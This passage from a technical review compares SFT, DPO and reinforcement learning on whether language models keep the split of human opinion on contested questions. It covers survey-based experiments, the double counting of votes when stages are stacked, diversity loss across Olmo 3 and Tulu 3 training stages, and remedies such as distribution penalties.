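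Raghavendra and colleagues scored the four tasks (summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics) by accuracy or by win rate against reference answers. None of these tasks tests whether a model preserves a split in human judgments. A larger share of preference data may well produce better summaries and still make the model's answers to a 70/30 item more one-sided. The price difference also shrinks on contested items with listed options, because an SFT record for these items is only a vote and nobody has to write an answer.

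### What comparisons teach that imitation does not

A comparison identifies a plausible response that is worse than another. SFT trains the model only on the target response. This lowers the combined probability of all other responses, because probabilities must sum to 1, but it does not specifically target the plausible but worse response.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) illustrates the difference between DPO and SFT with three responses, of which people preferred the first to the second. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has zero DPO loss, because it never produces the rejected response. SFT on the preferred response reaches zero loss only when the policy produces it every time. SFT therefore fixes the whole distribution, while DPO does not constrain the third response.

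Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, measured what the rejected responses add. They rewrote American survey questions as conversational queries and trained four models to answer like each of 13 demographic groups. In each pair, the preferred response gave the group's most common answer and the rejected one gave a different answer. SFT used only the preferred responses, while DPO used both. They tested the models on new questions where the groups' most common answers differed.

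| Training | Model favours its own group's top answer | Model favours another group's top answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| SFT | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

SFT raised both rates, so part of its gain came from a general shift towards popular answers. DPO raised the first rate and lowered the second. The rejected answers evidently helped the model learn a group's typical position. However, the targets were always the most common answer, and Zhao and colleagues make no claim about reproducing the spread of opinion within a group.

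On a contested item, comparisons are most useful between two responses that express the same opinion. Annotators who disagree about opinions A and B may still agree that one statement of A is clearer or less rude than another. Training on such pairs can improve how the model argues for each side without using annotators' votes on which side is right. Group Distributional Preference Optimization similarly compares responses only after fixing the belief.

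### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same answers

No published experiment appears to have trained models with SFT, PPO and DPO on the same contested human labels and compared how closely each matches the human distribution. The nearest studies either compare two of the methods or use GRPO in place of PPO.

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with DPO on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Each SFT record described a participant, the experimental condition and the question, with the participant's answer as the target. DPO used that answer as the preferred response and another participant's different answer as the rejected one. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between Llama-3-8B's answers and people's answers, with every scale converted to 0 to 1.

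| Test | Before training | SFT | DPO | People, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New studies | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.125 |
| New conditions in known studies | 0.219 | 0.077 | 0.208 | 0.090 |
| New questions in known studies | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.225 | 0.086 |

SFT was closer than DPO to the human distribution in all three tests, and the same was true of a larger Qwen model on new studies. DPO was better at predicting individuals in new studies, with a normalised accuracy of 72.6% against SFT's 69.1%. Both results fit the algebra, since a model agrees with individuals most often when it favours the typical answer.

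Ziaei's study comes closest to a three-way comparison. It trained Qwen 3.5 9B on answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey in 12 countries and tested it on six other questions. Each prompt described a respondent's age, sex, country, religion and general values in about 60 words. It ran GRPO twice. One run rewarded the model for guessing the respondent's exact answer and penalized wrong guesses less the closer they were. The other based the reward on how common the answer was in that country. The spread ratio in the table is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers, so 1 is ideal.

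| Training | Exact answers correct | Wasserstein distance | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| SFT | 52.9% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| DPO | 53.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| GRPO, exact-answer reward | 38.6% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| GRPO, popularity reward | 47.5% | 0.84 | 0.21 |

Here DPO came closer to the human distributions than SFT, the opposite of Kolluri and colleagues' result. A likely reason is that Ziaei used each model's single most probable answer for every simulated respondent. On the running item, a model that had learned the 70/30 split perfectly would answer A for everyone, so it would appear not to have learned the split. The test therefore measures how answers vary between descriptions of people, but not the variation captured in the SFT model's answer probabilities. It also used only six questions, and the confidence intervals for the two distances overlap widely.

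Ziaei sampled from the DPO model at temperature 1. Only 7.1% of its answers changed, and the distance stayed at 0.73. DPO had left little probability on other answers, as expected with β = 0.05. At that setting, if the reference model gives two answers equal probability, a 7–3 vote leads to optimal odds of more than 20 million to 1 for the majority answer. The study did not repeat this check on the SFT model, where it would have been most informative. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches the full distribution of answers. Squared error drives a model towards the average answer for each description, an effect Ziaei attributes to cross-entropy training.

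The popularity reward is calculated from a distribution but doesn't train the model to match it. It divides an answer's share by the share of the most common answer, so on the running item A always earns 1 and B always earns 0.43. A policy maximises this reward by answering A every time. The reward for an answer stays fixed however often the model gives it, whereas the distribution rewards that work decrease as an answer becomes more common in the model's own samples.

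*PolyAlign* (2026) compares SFT and DPO on free text in eight combinations of model and language. Its version of SFT weights each type of interaction equally, so that frequent types do not dominate. Its version of DPO adds an estimate of how far a response is from human ones. The modified DPO had a better overall score than ordinary DPO in all eight settings and beat the balanced SFT in five. It was less stable than SFT, because errors in the estimated distance train the policy towards a distorted version of human responses.

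### Counting the same split twice

Developers usually run SFT first and preference training second. On a contested item, this order can count the votes twice. Suppose SFT has learned the running item perfectly, so the model's odds of A against B are 7 to 3. That model becomes the reference model for PPO or DPO, and a reward fitted to the same votes has a gap of ln(7/3). The optimum is then

π(A)/π(B) = (7/3) × exp[ln(7/3)/β] = (7/3)^(1 + 1/β)

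With β = 1, the odds are 49 to 9, or about 84/16, so the second stage has made a correct model wrong. In Bayesian terms, the reference model is a prior that already includes the votes, and the second stage counts them again as evidence.

| Human share for A, learned by SFT | After reward training with β = 1 | With β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 52% | 61% |
| 60% | 69% | 98.9% |
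| 70% | 84% | 99.99% |
| 90% | 98.8% | over 99.99% |

Votes from new annotators would not solve the problem. If they also split 70/30, the reward gap and the result would be the same. Repeating the second stage makes the problem worse. With β = 1 and the latest model as the reference each time, A's share rises from 84% to 93% and then 97%.

The reward would preserve a correct split only if it measured the reference model's remaining error. With β = 1, a reward gap equal to the human log-odds minus the reference model's log-odds does this, and the gap is zero when the reference model already matches the votes. Ordinary preference data don't include this correction, because annotators report which response they prefer without knowing how often the model already gives it.

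Reversing the order also avoids double counting. The SFT loss contains no reference model, so its minimum is at 70/30 wherever training starts.

### Where post-training loses variety

The double-counting calculation assumes that the first stage of SFT preserves the split, but this stage often removes much of the variety in a model's outputs because its training data contain little variety.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open family of 7-billion-parameter models, through each training stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The Think version learns to reason before answering, the Instruct version answers directly, and RL-Zero goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes as a percentage of the pretrained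 model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but lost diversity at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. Think's SFT examples came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a broader mixture. Instruct started from Think's SFT model and recovered some of the variety that Think had lost. These results are consistent with the SFT objective, which trains a model to copy the distribution in its data. If the data contain only one or two models' answers to each prompt, the trained model's answers will be equally narrow.

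Some of the lost diversity is desirable, because wrong answers disappear. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 38% of the loss remained on a programming test and 83% on an instruction-following test. Removing wrong answers does not justify a loss of diversity in opinions. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of its diversity. Its responses still often contradicted one another, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected different viewpoints or incoherence.

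Ziaei found a similar pattern in another family, Tulu 3, built on Llama 3.1 70B. The spread ratio on the World Values Survey was 1.22 for the pretrained model, 0.59 after SFT, 0.64 after DPO and 0.60 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Accuracy rose by less than one point at the SFT stage. The pretrained model's answers were too varied, so some narrowing was an improvement, but SFT made them much less varied than human answers.

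The loss was uneven between countries. At the SFT stage, the ratio fell from 1.21 to 0.81 for five rich Western countries and from 1.22 to 0.43 for the other seven. DPO on survey answers then widened the gap, and Nigeria ended at 0.11. Qwen 3.5 9B, a model from a different family, showed almost no gap between the two groups, so the base model matters as well as the method.

Self-distillation, a newer kind of training stage, can narrow a model further. The same model acts as student and teacher, and the teacher is given a correct answer before it grades the student's attempt word by word. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, show that common answers are more likely to serve as this example, and that the teacher then favours attempts that resemble it. Self-distillation can therefore widen the gap between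 two equally correct answers, which the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leaves unchanged. In a test with several correct routes through a graph, the self-distilled model matched GRPO's accuracy on familiar graphs but explored fewer kinds of route.

### Losing the ability to take the other side

A narrow default would matter less if users could still get another perspective by asking. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users can. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one end, then instructed them to answer from the other.

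SFT on three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 all made the trained side dominant in ordinary answers and gradually made the instruction to take the opposite side stop working. A weaker KL penalty made the second effect worse. That effect also appeared in free-form answers, though later, and on topics that the training data did not cover. SFT did not prevent this because its labels contained only one side, like those of the running item after a majority vote.

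The models mostly lost the ability to tell which answer matched the requested perspective. Less often, a model recognised the right answer but did not give it. Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama models only to identify which answer expressed which perspective. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models largely kept their default answers. A developer who wants a consistent default can therefore restore much of the lost flexibility with separate training. However, the recognition questions resembled the steering instructions, and that similarity may explain some of the recovery.

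### Ways to keep the split

Training on the distribution last has the most evidence supporting it. Kolluri and colleagues started with chat models that had already been through preference training, and SFT on people's answers still brought them much closer to the human distributions. On one of two test surveys, fine-tuning on SubPOP brought a chat model almost as close to people's answers as a model without chat training. These tests used survey and experiment questions with listed options, so they do not show how much of the earlier training's benefit to ordinary conversation remains after the last stage.

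Restricting preference training to uncontested items may improve quality, but it could still change the splits on contested ones. In Dierking and colleagues' results, one-sided training on some topics changed the models' answers on others. Huang and colleagues' weights partly apply such a restriction, and Ali and colleagues' comparison of rules for handling disagreement included DPO on unanimous ratings only, but it measured toxicity and emotional awareness. Neither study shows whether splits survive on the items left out. Dropping contested items also prevents double counting only if the model does not apply what it learns from the remaining items to the dropped ones.

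Another option is to keep the reward and add a penalty for departing from a target mix of opinions. Dierking and colleagues derive the optimum. In the notation used here, if λ is the strength of the new penalty and β that of the usual one, the share of each opinion is proportional to

(share at the ordinary optimum)^(β/(β + λ)) × (target share)^(λ/(β + λ))

On the running item, with β = 0.1 and an even reference model, the optimal policy without a penalty answers A 99.98% of the time. A penalty of λ = 0.9 lowers this to 83%, and λ = 9 lowers it to 72%. Within each opinion, the policy still follows the distribution of wordings that the reward favours.

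Stance-distribution matching, the practical version of the method, uses a language model to rate the position each response takes. It pools these ratings over all relevant prompts, because estimating the mix of positions for each prompt would take too many samples. In a preliminary test with two settings, it raised the reward on one cultural dimension and moved the mix of positions on another closer to its target. However, a pooled target does not guarantee a split on any single prompt. A model could meet a 70/30 target by always answering A on 70% of the prompts and always answering B on the rest.

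Ziaei tried a remedy that needs no further training, sending 5% of the questions to a model without survey training and the rest to the DPO model. The spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, but accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Nigeria's ratio rose only from 0.13 to 0.36. Mixing can restore a split only as far as the second model reproduces it. If one model always answers A and the other answers A half the time, the second model would have to receive 60% of the questions to produce a 70/30 split, and that same mixture would be wrong for an item that splits 90/10.
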